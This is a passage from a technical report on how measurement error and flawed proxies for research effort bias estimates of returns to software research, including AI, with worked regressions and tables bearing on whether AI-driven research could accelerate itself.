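If error made up 27 percent of the variation in test counts that is unrelated to $\log A$, the true $r$ would be 1, and the corrected exponents would both be about 0.54. Epoch AI treats the published figure as weak evidence against self-accelerating progress, provided that AI research resembles work on chess engines. Moderate noise in the test counts would remove that evidence.

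The evidence was never strong, since the estimate of 0.825 is only 1.2 standard errors below 1. Sampling error could have moved the estimate in either direction, but attenuation would have moved it down. With $m = 0.73$ and $\gamma$ held at 0.42, the range within one standard error of the estimate shifts from 0.68–0.98 to 0.84–1.16.

It's hard to say whether 0.73 is realistic, because Erdil and colleagues don't report how reliable test counts are as a measure of effort. Errors that are independent from day to day would mostly cancel over the two weeks between efficiency readings, since averaging 15 such errors cuts their typical size by a factor of nearly four. A conditional reliability of 0.73 would probably require errors that last for weeks or months, such as a long stretch in which developers ran many tests of trivial changes. The overall reliability could still be high. If $\log A$ accounted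 for half of the variance in the log test counts, an $m$ of 0.73 would correspond to a $\kappa$ of about 0.87.

The correction is also only a rough guide because the identity describes an ordinary regression, while the study used maximum likelihood with random shocks that allow for sudden jumps. This gives the 2020 jump much less weight than an ordinary regression would. In the study's model, the typical size of the shocks also depends on research effort, so the estimate of $\lambda$ depends on the size of the fluctuations as well as on average growth. Noise in the proxy may weaken one of these sources of information more than the other. Erdil and colleagues found that the assumed form of the shocks substantially affects the estimates of $\lambda$, $\beta$ and $r$.

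The value of $\gamma$ is also an approximation, taken from two average growth rates instead of a regression on the full series. This matters less, because raising $\gamma$ from 0.2 to 0.6 only lowers the value of $m$ that brings $r$ to 1 from 0.79 to 0.65.

Two of the identity's other assumptions could fail in ways that are harder to assess. Developers may run more tests when they expect rapid progress, which would make effort depend partly on the growth it is supposed to explain. Erdil and colleagues say this could bias the result in either direction, and they did not correct for it. The Elo figures may also contain errors. If the rating at the start of an interval is too high, growth over the interval looks too low, which exaggerates $\beta$. The estimate of $\lambda$ also shifts, so the net effect on $r$ is unclear.

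### US productivity, where r barely moves

Attenuation is more serious in the US productivity data, but it barely affects the ratio $r$. The fitted $r$ is 0.245 and the growth ratio is 0.27, so under the identity the true value of $r$ must lie between them.

| Conditional reliability m | Corrected r, Stockfish | Corrected r, US productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no error) | 0.83 | 0.245 |
| 0.9 | 0.88 | 0.248 |
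| 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.250 |
| 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.252 |
| 0.5 | 1.23 | 0.259 |
| Approaching 0 | 2.4 | 0.27 |

Even if noise had halved the estimate of $\lambda$ ($m = 0.5$), the corrected $r$ would only be about 0.26, although $\lambda$ would rise from 1.33 to 2.7 and $\beta$ from 5.4 to 10.3. A $\lambda$ of 2.7 would mean that doubling research effort multiplies productivity growth by more than six, which is hard to believe. Tadepalli, for example, restricts $\lambda$ to at most 1. But the published estimate of $\lambda$ has such a large standard error that its high value could be due to chance, so that value doesn't rule out substantial attenuation.

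Noise can still make this $r$ less precise. When progress is close to steady, noise shrinks $\hat\lambda$ and $\hat\beta$ together, and a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers is unstable. Erdil and colleagues found a bootstrap standard error of 17.4 for the US ratio and explain that the theoretical standard error is infinite. The standard error falls to 0.06 only when they restrict the bootstrap to samples with a positive $\lambda$. So the near-immunity to bias is useful only to someone who already accepts that research effort raises productivity.

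### Estimators that keep the noise out of the slope

The two-variable regression is only one way to estimate $r$. Random error affects the alternatives differently, as the following original calculations show.

The simplest alternative regresses $\log A$ on $\log I$. On a balanced growth path, the Jones law reduces to

$$\log A = \text{constant} + r\log I$$

The slope is $r$, and a noisy proxy reduces it to $\kappa r$. The textbook result applies directly, so the bias is always downward. It is usually small because the overall reliability $\kappa$ includes the trend. In the invented eight-year series above, $\kappa$ was 0.98 in levels, which would lower $r$ by only 2 percent. Even a small reduction can matter near the threshold. With a $\kappa$ of 0.95, a true $r$ of 1.05 would appear as just under 1. The larger weakness is the assumption of steady growth. For a series like Stockfish's, where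 growth was slowing, this regression can overstate $r$ for the same reason that the growth ratio does.

A third approach is to assume a value for $\lambda$. Bloom and colleagues set it to 1 and study research productivity, which is the growth rate of $A$ divided by research effort. In logarithms, the Jones law then becomes

$$\log g_A - x^* = \log\theta - \beta\log A + (e - u)$$

The proxy is now on the left-hand side, so its error $u$ does not bias $\hat\beta$. Because $\lambda$ is assumed to be 1, $r$ is $1/\beta$.

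Bloom and colleagues calculate $\beta$ by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the growth rate of $A$. For computer chips, research productivity fell by about 7 percent a year while the number of transistors per chip grew by 35 percent, so $\beta$ is 0.2 and $r$ is 5. For the US economy, their working paper gives a $\beta$ of 3.4, or an $r$ of 0.29. According to Erdil and colleagues, the published version gives a $\beta$ of 3.1, or an $r$ of 0.32. Both values of $r$ are close to the growth ratio of 0.27.

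This approach replaces the attenuation problem with an assumption about $\lambda$. If the true $\lambda$ isn't 1, the estimate obeys

$$\frac{1}{\hat r} = \frac{\lambda}{r} + (1-\lambda)\gamma$$

When the true $\lambda$ is below 1, this is again a weighted average, but now the estimate $\hat r$ lies between the true $r$ and the growth ratio. Assuming too high a $\lambda$ pulls $\hat r$ toward the growth ratio, whereas noise in the two-variable regression pushes it away. If the published Stockfish exponents were exactly right, fixing $\lambda$ at 1 would raise the estimate of $r$ from 0.825 to about 1.37, across the threshold, even without measurement error.

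Bloom and colleagues defend their choice partly by arguing that their wage-adjusted proxy already allows for declining talent, since a less able researcher on a lower salary adds less to measured effort. They also argue that duplication should matter less when research expands gradually, and they note that economists don't agree on a value for $\lambda$. As a check, they repeat their main calculations with $\lambda = 3/4$. Their main finding, that research productivity has fallen sharply, doesn't depend on the exact value of $\lambda$. Whether $r$ is above or below 1 can depend on it, as the Stockfish example shows, but $r$ for the US economy is too far below 1 for $\lambda$ to change the result.

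### Random error in a growth ratio

Input error makes the average of many growth ratios slightly too high, rather than flattening a slope as it does in a regression. This happens because the error is in the denominator, where making the denominator too small raises the ratio more than making it too large by the same amount lowers it.

A forum summary of Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* lists recent growth rates for AI labs of about 1.3 per year for compute and 0.85 for labour, and gives compute a weight of about 0.67. The weighted growth rate of research input is then about 1.15. Software grows at 1.1 in the same calculation, so the ratio of software growth to input growth is 0.96.

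Suppose true input growth is 1.15, but the measured figure is equally likely to be 0.3 too low or 0.3 too high. The analyst divides 1.1 by either 0.85 or 1.45 and gets 1.29 or 0.76. The average is 1.03, about 7 percent above the true ratio. In general, the proportional bias is about the error's variance divided by the square of true input growth.

This upward bias is much smaller than the uncertainty. A 7 percent bias raises the average from 0.96 to 1.03, but any single estimate is off by 0.2 or more. The same is true in Tadepalli's simulations. With software growth fixed at 0.92, their range for labour growth gives an $r$ from 0.80 to 1.44. The average of those ratios is only about 1 percent above the central value, and the median, which Tadepalli reports, isn't shifted.

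Labour growth is also the denominator in Tadepalli's second condition for acceleration. Overestimating labour growth makes both conditions harder to meet, so the error can't cancel between them.

A longer period also helps, unlike with attenuation. If the errors at the start and end of the record are independent, their effect on average annual growth is inversely proportional to the number of years between them. Their effect on the growth ratio depends on their size relative to the total rise in log effort. In the data that Erdil and colleagues used for computer vision, the number of publishing authors grew several hundredfold between 2012 and 2022, judging by the growth ratio. Independent errors of 20 percent in the first and last counts would bias that ratio upward by only about 0.2 percent. For linear programming, the number of authors grew only about fourfold over 20 years, and the same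 errors would cause an upward bias of about 4 percent and a typical error of about 19 percent in either direction.

| Method | Where the noise enters | Average effect on r | Published use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log growth on log A and log I | Explanatory variable | Pushes r away from the growth ratio | Stockfish and US productivity, through maximum likelihood |
| Log A on log I | Explanatory variable | Multiplies r by κ | None of the estimates above |
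| λ fixed at 1 | Outcome | Very little, but a wrong λ biases r | Bloom and colleagues |
| Growth ratio | Denominator | Slightly upward | Cunningham and colleagues, Tadepalli |

### Which AI estimates attenuation can affect

Among the software estimates whose method is known, only the Stockfish figure comes from fitting changes in effort over a year or less. Attenuation can therefore noticeably bias only that figure, and would bias it downward.

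Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) runs regressions on a panel of four AI labs from 2014 to 2024, but it estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour rather than $r$. This elasticity measures how readily the two replace each other when their relative price changes. Noise in the measured prices could bias that estimate toward zero too, and comparing each lab with itself over time, as the paper does, tends to make the bias worse. In the robustness checks for the version that treats compute as a simple quantity, the estimated elasticity ranges from 0.89 to 2.64, and the lowest value comes from changing how compute prices are calculated. That sensitivity suggests a similar regression for $r$ would need much better data.

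The other AI estimates are growth ratios or, like the four Bayesian estimates, closely related to them. The Bayesian model includes random shocks to software progress but treats the author counts as exact, so the published intervals do not account for error in this proxy.

Several later estimates inherit these properties. Davidson and Houlden write in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Besiroglu and colleagues, which appear to be the Epoch AI figures. Tadepalli's comparison describes Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 as doubling times divided by input growth, which is again a growth ratio.

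Correcting these estimates for attenuation would be a mistake. Random error in headcount already biases a growth ratio slightly upward, so raising an estimate of 1.07 to allow for that error would increase the bias. A growth ratio is far more vulnerable to a proxy with the wrong trend. If headcount grows 20 percent faster than true research effort, $r$ comes out 17 percent too low, however long the record is.

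## What each measure of research effort gets wrong

Existing estimates of $r$ measure research effort by publications, staff numbers or computing power, and each measure leaves out part of that effort. The omission does not bias $r$ if the missing share stays constant, so the bias depends on whether the missing part grows faster or slower than the recorded part.

### Authors and papers

Erdil and colleagues counted how many different people had written papers in each field, using OpenAlex, a public database of scholarly publications. OpenAlex labels papers with numbered topics called "concepts", and they chose the concepts that seemed to fit each field best. The last column of the table is this report's own calculation, the growth rate of $A$ divided by the growth ratio they report.

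| Field | Concepts a paper must have | Period | Doubling time of A | Implied yearly rise in authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | Computer vision and deep learning | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 89% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 58% |
| SAT solvers | Boolean satisfiability problem | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 9% |
| Linear programming | Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 8% |

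Counting authors gives someone who wrote one paper the same weight as someone who wrote ten. It may also give someone who applies linear programming to airline schedules the same weight as someone who makes the solvers faster. These errors matter only if the mix of authors changes over time.

The computer vision count has a more serious problem, because it includes only papers labeled as both computer vision and deep learning. Deep learning was new to the field in 2012, so the count starts from a very low base, and a vision researcher who later switched to it from older methods is counted as new effort. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures often grow far faster than broad ones when a field is young. If true effort in computer vision had grown by 58 percent a year instead of 89 percent, the growth ratio would be 2.0 instead of 1.45. But author counts leave out the computing power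 that researchers use for experiments. If that grew faster than the number of authors, the published ratio is too high. Erdil and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of input and say there is too little data to choose in a more principled way.

Ho and Whitfill took their 2025 estimates from the same database with the same Bayesian approach. They describe their proxy as the number of papers, reasoning that more productive researchers publish more and should count for more. Chan and colleagues describe the same proxy as the number of unique authors, so it's unclear which series produced the estimates. If researchers publish more papers each over time, a paper count grows faster than an author count and gives a lower $r$. The central estimate for computer vision fell from 1.44 in the 2024 survey to 1.26, although both used the same two concepts. A paper count that grew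 about 14 percent faster than the author count would explain the fall, but revisions to the database might also explain it.

For language models, Ho and Whitfill counted papers labelled with both natural language processing and deep learning. They point out that this misses useful work from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses residual connections (shortcuts that let information skip layers), which drew heavily on computer vision. Counting every vision paper would capture such work but also add a lot of unrelated work. Paper counts also miss people who train models inside companies and publish nothing. If the number of these people grows faster than the number of papers, the estimate of $r$ is too high.

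### Staff at AI companies

Company headcounts include operations and product staff as well as researchers and engineers. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu take their staff figures from PitchBook, a commercial database on companies that doesn't separate the two groups. They note that this causes no bias if the ratio of research to operations staff stays constant.

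The assumption that researchers make up a constant share of staff is doubtful for companies that have recently started selling products. Suppose researchers fall from 80 to 50 percent of staff over four years, while total staff grows at 0.85 per year. The number of researchers then grows at 0.73 per year, and a growth ratio based on total staff is 14 percent too low.

Rapid hiring may have a similar effect. Erdil and colleagues point out that the newest researchers in a field may be less productive than average, and that adjusting for wages may not fully correct for this. If so, even an accurate count of researchers grows faster than the effort they supply.

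### Experiments and final training runs

AI companies divide their research computing between experiments and the final training runs that produce released models. Experiments are closer to what research effort means in the Jones law, but outsiders mostly have estimates for final runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its R&D compute for final runs and 90 percent for experiments, defined as training that did not directly affect a public product. They cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

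This split affects $r$ only if it changes over time. If a company went over five years from spending equally on experiments and final runs to spending nine times as much on experiments, its experimental compute would grow 0.44 per year faster than its final-run compute.

The choice of series also affects the estimated returns. The table uses software growth of 1.1 per year and treats compute as the only research input.

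| Compute series | Growth per year | Growth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, since 2010 | 4–5x | 0.68–0.79 |
| OpenAI's compute spending, since late 2022 | 3.7x | 0.85 |
| Worldwide stock of AI chips | 3.3x | 0.92 |

None of the three is a direct measure of experiments. Final runs give the lowest ratio and are the easiest series to find for individual models.

### The panel of four AI labs

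Whitfill and Wu assembled the most detailed public data on inputs at individual labs. Their 27 yearly observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. They used the data to estimate how easily compute and labour replace each other, but anyone estimating $r$ from lab data would need the same variables.

| Variable | Main source | How they filled the gaps |
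|---|---|---|
| Staff | PitchBook | Total staff stand in for researchers |
| Training compute | Epoch AI's list of notable models, summed by year | Previous year's figure if a lab released no major model |
| Research compute | One-third of training compute | Same ratio for every lab and year |
| Wages | Accounts of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018) | Job postings, salary websites, visa data and news reports |
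| Compute prices | Cloud rental rates | Guesses about each lab's mix of chips |

Whitfill and Wu call research compute the coarsest of their variables. The one-third ratio of research to training compute comes from a report by the news outlet The Information about OpenAI's spending in 2024. For the same company and year, You's estimate puts experiments at nine times final training runs, a ratio 27 times as high. The two figures are probably based on different definitions of research and training. The fixed ratio is a larger concern because it makes research compute grow at exactly the same rate as training compute, so the panel contains no independent information about research compute.

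In Whitfill and Wu's second model, which produces one of their two main results, research depends on how many experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. They regress the log of research compute per employee on relative prices and the log of training compute, and get a coefficient of −0.10 on prices. They conclude that experiments and labour are strong complements, meaning that neither can make up for a lack of the other. But in their data, research compute is always one-third of training compute, which is already a control variable. Subtracting a control variable from the outcome doesn't change the other coefficients, so the regression is equivalent to one that explains headcount alone, and the data on research compute have no effect on the −0.10. This algebra is this report's own, but Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the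 fixed ratio in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

The wage data contain another kind of error because, for years with company accounts, the average wage is total staff costs divided by headcount. If the headcount is 10 percent too high, both the wage and the compute per employee come out about 10 percent too low. Because the error moves the outcome and the explanatory variable together, it pulls the estimated slope toward 1, rather than toward zero as in ordinary attenuation. In the simpler model, where the estimate is 2.58, this would understate how easily compute and labour replace each other.

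### When a proxy has the wrong trend

Suppose a proxy grows $\pi$ times as fast as true research effort. The growth ratio then gives

$$\frac{g_A}{\pi g_I} = \frac{r}{\pi}$$

With the 20 percent gap from the earlier headcount example, a true $r$ of 1.1 appears as 0.92.

Regressions don't avoid this problem. The following result is original and assumes that $\log A$ rises along a nearly straight line. If the log of the proxy drifts upward by an extra $\delta$ per year, the Jones law becomes

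$$y = a - \left(\beta + \frac{\lambda\delta}{g_A}\right)\log A + \lambda x^* + e$$

The estimate of $\lambda$ is correct, but $\beta$ comes out too high, because the regression interprets the extra growth in the proxy as effort that produced nothing. Dividing the two coefficients gives

$$\frac{1}{\hat r} = \frac{1}{r} + \frac{\delta}{g_A}$$

The estimates from the growth ratio, the regression of $\log A$ on $\log I$ and the method that fixes $\lambda$ at 1 all shift by $\delta/g_A$. Changing the method can reduce the effect of random noise, but it can't correct the bias from a wrong trend.

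For Stockfish, a true $r$ of 1 could produce the published estimate of 0.83 if developers ran roughly 12 percent more tests each year for the same real effort. This drift of about 0.12 per year is about half of the measured growth in tests.

Ho and Whitfill's two estimates for language models show how much the trend in measured effort matters. The estimate based on paper counts is 1.89. The other is the growth ratio of 0.96 from the previous section, which gives compute a weight of about two-thirds. It uses OpenAI's input growth rates after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which were 1.3 per year for compute and 0.85 for staff. If both calculations assume similar software growth, the paper count must have grown only about half as fast as the lab inputs.

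The weight on compute hardly affects $r$. In 2024, OpenAI spent 700 million dollars on salaries and 1 billion on research compute, so compute was 59 percent of the total. If we count only research staff, include their equity and use a broader definition of R&D, the share rises to about 75 percent. That change lowers $r$ only from 0.99 to 0.93. The estimate would be 1.29 with staff alone and 0.85 with compute alone.

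The calculation also uses growth in spending to measure growth in compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that no standard price index suits AI research, because compute prices fall quickly while wages don't. If the 1.3 is growth in dollars spent, and the price of compute falls by an assumed 0.3 per year, the amount of compute grows at 1.6 and $r$ falls to 0.81.

Ho and Whitfill worry more about the opposite bias, in which lab data make the estimate of $r$ too low. Lab data exclude university research, which AI companies often build on. Staff and compute probably grow more slowly at universities than at AI labs, so true effort grows more slowly than the lab figures suggest. As evidence, they note that companies own a growing share of large computing clusters and that universities produce a shrinking share of notable models.

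Giving outside research a small weight would move their estimate across the threshold. If outside research grows at an assumed 0.2 per year, a weight of 5 percent raises $r$ from 0.96 to 1, and a weight of 30 percent raises it to 1.27. Ho and Whitfill mention the main objection, that ideas from outside the labs may be much less useful because nobody knows whether they work at the scale of the largest models. That could justify a low weight for outside research, but probably not one below 5 percent.

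Even if the true $r$ is above 1, software progress might not accelerate. Ho and Whitfill point out that if compute stays fixed after automation and keeps its weight of two-thirds, only the remaining third of research input can grow. The relevant parameter is then $r/3$, which is below 1 for all of their central estimates.

### AI labour that headcounts miss

AI systems now do research work that doesn't appear in staff numbers. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits to over 80 percent between January 2025 and May 2026. It also reports that the share of R&D work its systems complete with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 percent between March and August 2026. If effort includes this work, it grows faster than headcount, and an estimate of $r$ based on headcount is too high.

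In a July 2026 post that Cunningham and colleagues quote, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how much of its total R&D spending goes to running these models. Their contribution to input growth depends on their share of spending at each moment, so even very fast growth can have a small effect when that share is small.

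As an example made up for this report, suppose that spending on running these models rises from 0.05 to 5 percent of R&D spending in six months. That hundredfold increase is a continuous growth rate of 9.2 per year. Multiplying this rate by the final share of 5 percent would add 0.46 to annual input growth, but the share was much lower for most of the period. Using the share at each moment adds only about 0.10. If other inputs and software both triple every year, counting this spending lowers $r$ from 1 to 0.93, or to 0.76 if the share instead rises from 0.2 to 20 percent.

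Missing AI labour matters little for estimates based on data up to 2024, because coding agents were still rare. Cunningham and colleagues leave AI labour out of input growth partly because their software growth rate dates from that year. Missing university research is probably a larger problem for these estimates. Combining 2024 software growth with 2026 input growth would create a new error, because the faster growth in effort would appear to have produced no extra progress.

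### Interpolated and carried-forward figures

Some errors don't bias the slope at all. Suppose an analyst knows a company's staff in 2020 and 2024 and draws a straight line between them. True staff numbers fluctuate around that line. The proxy is then smoother than true effort, whereas classical error makes it more variable. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and write it as

$$x = x^* + v$$

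where $v$ is unrelated to the assigned value $x^*$. Putting this into the simple model $y = a + \lambda x + e$ gives

$$y = a + \lambda x^* + (\lambda v + e)$$

The error becomes part of the residual, so the estimate of $\lambda$ is less precise but correct on average. In this invented example, log growth is again exactly $-3 + 0.5x$.

| Assigned log effort | True log effort | Log growth of A |
|---|---|---|
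| 3 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |

Average growth is −1.5 at an assigned value of 3 and −0.5 at an assigned value of 5, so the slope is 0.5, the true elasticity. Correcting this estimate for attenuation would make it too high.

The result requires accurate end points, since errors in either one carry over to the line between them. With $\log A$ in the regression, $v$ must also be unrelated to $\log A$. Interpolated effort may then be so close to a straight line that it is hard to distinguish from the trend in $A$. In that case the estimate of $\lambda$ is unbiased but may be very imprecise.

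Carrying the last figure forward, as Whitfill and Wu do for training compute, need not bias the estimated slope. If log compute rises by 1 every year and a new figure arrives every second year, the true value equals the assigned one in half the years and is 1 higher in the other half. The average gap of 0.5 changes only the intercept. But if the years without a major model cluster at one end of the record, the gap changes over time and creates a false trend.

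Interpolating software efficiency is more harmful. If an analyst spreads progress evenly over a four-year gap but uses annual figures for effort, measured progress no longer responds to annual changes in effort, and the estimate of $\lambda$ shrinks. Erdil and colleagues avoid this mismatch in their regression method by averaging effort over the same interval as growth.

Linearly interpolating $A$ rather than its logarithm also distorts $\beta$. Equal absolute gains mean that the growth rate falls by 1 percent for every 1 percent rise in $A$, so if effort is steady, the data within each gap imply a $\beta$ of about 1, whatever its true value. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues, in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, note that Bloom and colleagues used linear interpolation for missing crop yields. Crop yields are an output series, so interpolating them this way can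 distort $\beta$. But the effect depends on how many values were missing, and yields also grow roughly linearly across the whole dataset.

### When the same compute estimate affects both sides

Nobody observes software efficiency directly either. Cunningham and colleagues describe the usual method, which is to divide a measure of AI capability by training compute. The rest of the improvement then counts as software progress:

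$$A = \frac{C}{T}$$

where $C$ is capability and $T$ is training compute. An overestimate of $T$ therefore makes $A$ too low. If the analyst also uses training compute to measure research effort, the same mistake makes effort too high.

In a growth ratio, the two errors reinforce each other. Suppose software and research effort both grow at 1.1 per year, so that $r$ is 1, and compute has a weight of two-thirds in effort. If an analyst overestimates the growth of training compute by 0.1, measured software growth falls to 1.0 and measured effort growth rises to 1.17, so the estimate of $r$ is 0.86. If the error affected only effort, the estimate would be 0.94.

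Errors in individual years can even reverse the sign of an estimate. In the earlier eight-year series, annual changes in true log effort had a variance of 0.04 and the changes in the error had a variance of 0.18. Suppose the true $r$ is 1, progress is steady enough for $\log A$ to follow $r\log I$, and compute is the only input. If the error also enters $\log A$ with the opposite sign, a regression of changes in $\log A$ on changes in log effort gives

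$$\frac{0.04 - 0.18}{0.04 + 0.18} \approx -0.64$$

Attenuation alone would have reduced the slope to 0.18, but the shared error makes it negative.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict in the full Jones regression. Overestimating compute at the start of an interval makes $A$ look too low at that point, so growth to the next observation looks too high. It also makes effort in the same interval look too high. High effort then appears to coincide with fast growth, which raises the estimate of $\lambda$, but the noise in effort also lowers it.

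The current growth ratios mostly avoid this problem because they take effort from staff numbers, chip stocks or company spending. It would affect a regression for $r$ on the four-lab panel, because the panel derives research compute from training compute. Cunningham and colleagues warn that estimates of training compute since 2024 are uncertain, so the shared error could be large in the newest data.

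### Errors in software efficiency

Errors in $A$ affect the Jones regression even if effort is accurate and shares no error with $A$, because $A$ enters the regression twice. As with the Elo ratings for Stockfish, a starting value of $A$ that is too high makes growth over the interval look too low, which tends to exaggerate $\beta$.

The following approximation is original. It assumes exact data on effort and errors in $\log A$ that are small compared with its growth, independent from date to date and unrelated to effort. Let $G$ be the typical rise in $\log A$ over an interval, $V$ the variance of $\log A$ that is unrelated to effort, and $w$ the error in $\log A$. An error of $w$ at the start changes measured log growth by about $-w/G$, so the estimate of $\beta$ approaches

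$$\hat\beta \to \frac{V\beta + \text{var}(w)/G}{V+\text{var}(w)}$$

This is a weighted average of $\beta$ and $1/G$. Over short intervals, $G$ is small and $1/G$ is large, so $\hat\beta$ is usually too high. With annual data and an $A$ that triples each year, $1/G$ is only 0.91, so $\hat\beta$ would be too low if the true $\beta$ were above 0.91.

The estimate of $\lambda$ also changes. A regression of log growth on effort alone would be unaffected by these errors, so the two coefficients have to move together:

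$$\hat\lambda = \lambda + b(\hat\beta-\beta)$$

Here $b$ is the slope from regressing $\log A$ on log effort, which is roughly the growth ratio. When $\hat\beta$ is too high, the estimate of $r$ therefore moves toward the growth ratio, whereas noise in effort moves it away.

For example, let $\lambda = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $b = 2$, so the true $r$ is 1.25. If $\log A$ rises by 1.1 a year, the errors in measuring it have a standard deviation of 0.3 and $V$ is 0.05, then $\hat\beta$ is about 0.73, $\hat\lambda$ is about 1.15 and the estimated $r$ is 1.59. In the Stockfish data, errors in the Elo ratings would push the estimate from an ordinary regression up toward the growth ratio of 2.4, which would offset some of the downward bias from noisy test counts.

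The average growth rate of $A$ adds more uncertainty to the growth ratios. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of this rate for AI training. The last column divides each one by their input growth of $\ln 3$.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth of A per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| First training stage ("pretraining"), small models | 1.5x | 0.37 |
| Pretraining, largest models | 2.5x | 0.83 |
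| Pretraining, the figure they use | 3x | 1.00 |
| All stages, 2025 estimate | 3.5x | 1.14 |
| All stages, 2026 estimate | 10x | 2.10 |

The first two rows come from work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who found that software progress has mostly benefited large models. Cunningham and colleagues consider the usual formula, $A = C/T$, misspecified for this reason. They illustrate the problem with an extreme model in which capability is $\min(A,T)\cdot T$, so better software helps only if there is enough training compute to use it. When compute is the limiting factor, dividing capability by $T$ gives $T$, so growth in compute is mistaken for software progress.

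Chan and colleagues conclude that this would make historical estimates of $r$ too high for a future in which compute grows slowly. They also identify a downward bias, because most estimates ignore improvements after pretraining, such as further training and better tools.

The older software fields have similar problems. For SAT solvers, Erdil and colleagues inferred a two-year doubling time for software from the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and a paper that found software progress had at least as much impact as hardware progress. Because that finding gives only a lower limit, the growth rate of $A$, and with it the estimated $r$ of 3.54, may be too low.

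### How input growth changes the acceleration threshold

The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues shows how much these errors could matter. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

$$r \times \varepsilon_{R} \times 6.5 > 1$$

where $\varepsilon_R$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The 6.5 is the number of index points gained when log training compute, or by assumption $\log A$, rises by 1. With $r = 1$, $\varepsilon_R$ must exceed $1/6.5$, which is the 15 percent given earlier.

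The 9 percent comparison figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. The company's models had improved by 16 points since February 2025, when the productivity gain was not clearly above zero. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded.

The table recalculates the requirement for different rates of input growth, keeping software growth at 3x a year.

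| True growth in research effort | r | Required rise per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 4.3x a year (AI labour reaches 20% of spending) | 0.76 | 20% |
| 3x a year (the published calibration) | 1.00 | 15% |
| 2.6x a year (staff double and compute triples, with weights of one-third and two-thirds) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 2x a year | 1.58 | 10% |
| 1.9x a year | 1.71 | 9% |

The last row closes the gap, but it requires research effort to grow much more slowly than the lab data suggest. (The row's $r$ is slightly below the 1.8 given earlier because of rounding.) If outside research grows at 0.2 per year while effort at the labs triples, outside research would need a weight of about one-half to slow growth that much. A weight that large is possible if labs depend heavily on published research, but it is much more than the 5 percent that would move Ho and Whitfill's estimate across 1.

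Measurement error may also bias the slope of 6.5 toward zero. The slope comes from regressing the capability index on log training compute across many models, and outsiders have to estimate much of that compute. If the compute figures have a reliability of 0.9, the true slope is about 7.2 and the requirement falls from 15 to 14 percent. The effect is small because training compute varies over many orders of magnitude.

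The 9 percent figure is probably a bigger problem than either the input growth or the slope. The reported gain is likely exaggerated, and, as Cunningham and colleagues note, labour is only part of research input. They cite an estimate that researcher salaries are about a third of the cost of training a model. If labour has a weight of one-third in research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises effort by only about 3 percent per index point. Closing the gap would then require an $r$ of about 5.3, which means true research effort would have grown by only about 23 percent a year.

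## Bounds from running the regression in both directions

Nobody has measured how reliable the proxies for research effort are, so the size of the attenuation is unknown, but running the regression in both directions can bound it. An analyst regresses growth on the proxy, then the proxy on growth. With classical error, the first slope is too small and the reciprocal of the second is too large, so the true elasticity lies between them.

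### Why the two slopes enclose the true one

In the simple model, log growth is $y = a + \lambda x + e$ and the proxy is $x^* = x + u$. The ordinary regression gives a slope of $b = \kappa\lambda$, which is too small. The reverse regression has a slope of $\text{cov}(x^*,y)/\text{var}(y)$, which measures effort per unit of growth. Inverting it gives a second estimate of $\lambda$:

$$\frac{\text{var}(y)}{\text{cov}(x^*,y)} = \frac{\lambda^2\,\text{var}(x)+\text{var}(e)}{\lambda\,\text{var}(x)} = \lambda + \frac{\text{var}(e)}{\lambda\,\text{var}(x)}$$

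The proxy's error $u$ affects neither the variance of $y$ nor the covariance, so it has dropped out. The regression's own error $e$ now causes the bias, which is upward when $\lambda$ is positive. Dividing the second estimate by the first gives

$$\frac{\text{var}(y)\,\text{var}(x^*)}{\text{cov}(x^*,y)^2} = \frac{1}{R^2}$$

where $R^2$ is the squared correlation between the proxy and log growth. The true elasticity therefore satisfies

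$$b \le \lambda \le \frac{b}{R^2}$$

In the earlier four-year example, log growth depended on effort alone and the true elasticity was 0.5. Suppose other influences also change log growth by +0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 in the four years. This pattern is unrelated to effort or to the proxy's error. The covariance is still 2 and the proxy's variance is still 5, but the variance of log growth rises from 1 to 1.25. The ordinary regression gives 2/5, or 0.4, and the reverse regression gives 1.25/2, or 0.625.

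Each end of the range is correct under an extreme assumption about why the points scatter around the line. The lower end is correct if the proxy measures research effort perfectly, and the upper end if growth follows effort exactly, so that errors in the proxy cause all the scatter.

Frisch derived the result in *Statistical Confluence Analysis by Means of Complete Regression Systems* (1934) by treating both variables as noisy measures of quantities that lie exactly on a line. The product of their reliabilities must then equal the observed $R^2$, so neither reliability can be lower than $R^2$. Erickson's *Restricting Regression Slopes in the Errors-in-Variables Model by Bounding the Error Correlation* (1993) credits the bound to a 1921 work by Gini.

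### A narrow range that can miss the truth

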